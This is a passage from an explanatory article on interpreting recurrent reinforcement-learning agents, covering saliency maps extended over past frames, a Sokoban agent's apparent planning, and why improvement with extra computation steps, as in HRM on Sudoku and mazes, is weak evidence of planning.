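| Frames 1 to 10 | 0.10 | 2% |
| All 11 | 0.00 | 1% |

An ordinary saliency map uses the comparison in the second row, where the wall is hidden only in the current frame. This barely changes the agent's choice, so the map would show the wall as almost irrelevant. But if the wall had been missing from every frame, the agent would almost certainly have gone straight ahead.

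The map would also mislead anyone trying to change the agent's behavior. If the wall really disappeared at frame 11 and the agent waited at the fork, the plan would weaken by a tenth on each frame and fall below 0.5 on the seventh. An engineer who tested the change for one frame would conclude that removing the wall has no effect, but the agent would soon become more likely to go straight. A real agent may respond sooner, later or never, and the Sokoban agent sometimes kept its old route after Bush and colleagues removed a wall.

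### Tracing the action further back

Extending the map to earlier frames gives a better answer. Hiding the wall in frame 1 has a larger effect than hiding it in frame 11, which correctly suggests that the agent decided early. But the agent is still more likely than not to take the detour, because it rebuilds the plan from the later frames. Hiding the wall in any other single frame lowers p by at most 0.1. No frame appears decisive when tested alone, since the others can partly replace it, so the experimenter has to hide the wall in all of them at once to see their combined effect.

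The fourth row shows that nearly all of the wall's influence reaches the action through the carried state. Intervening on that state alone would show only that something in it mattered. To identify the wall as the cause, the experimenter has to change the earlier frames and check what happens to the plan.

Researchers have begun to measure influence over time. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a measure of how much different states matter for an agent's actions and when they matter. In a more direct test, researchers froze the state of MemJev, the robot controller with recurrent visual memory, once the robot began to act. MemJev chose as accurately as usual for the first 12 seconds and then less accurately, so its later decisions depended partly on what the state had stored while the robot was acting.

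Even an attribution that covers every past frame has limits. Editing the wall out of a recording creates a history that could never have happened, because if the wall had been missing from the start, the agent would have walked a different way and seen different frames. Rerunning the game without the wall avoids this, but it also changes everything that follows, which makes it harder to tell which later frame mattered.

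Attribution also divides credit among inputs, so it leaves out the amount of computation. In the corridor levels, the Sokoban agent pushes the wrong box if it must act at once and the right one after a few thinking steps. The board is identical in every frame, so no part of the image explains the difference, which comes from the extra computation.

### When more steps help without a plan

Recurrent state can support computation, but it is a mistake to conclude that an agent is planning just because it improves with more steps. Bush and colleagues warn that other mechanisms could produce the same improvement. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. Improvement with extra steps doesn't establish any of these, even after an experimenter has ruled out side effects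 such as warm-up.

Graves's network for counting 1s improved with more updates even though it had no actions to plan. On Sudoku, HRM's answers contain fewer errors after each step, which Rodrigues and Kang describe as iterative refinement of a candidate solution. In one caption they call the high-level state a "dynamic plan", but "draft" seems a better word, because filling in a Sudoku grid involves no sequence of future actions whose consequences the model could predict. They also report that Ren and Liu (2026) regard HRM as a structured guesser.

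A lack of improvement over later steps is equally poor evidence that an agent has no plan. On mazes, HRM's answers largely settled after the first update, because the model could work out most of the route at once. A test that measured only later improvement would miss this early planning.

If an agent does better with more thinking time, that is still a good reason to look for a plan, and in Sokoban the corridor levels and the edits to the state are strong evidence of one. But even in Sokoban, reading the state too early gives the wrong idea of what the agent will do. In a corridor level, a monitor that decoded the plan after the first tick would report a first push that the agent would never make if it had enough further ticks.
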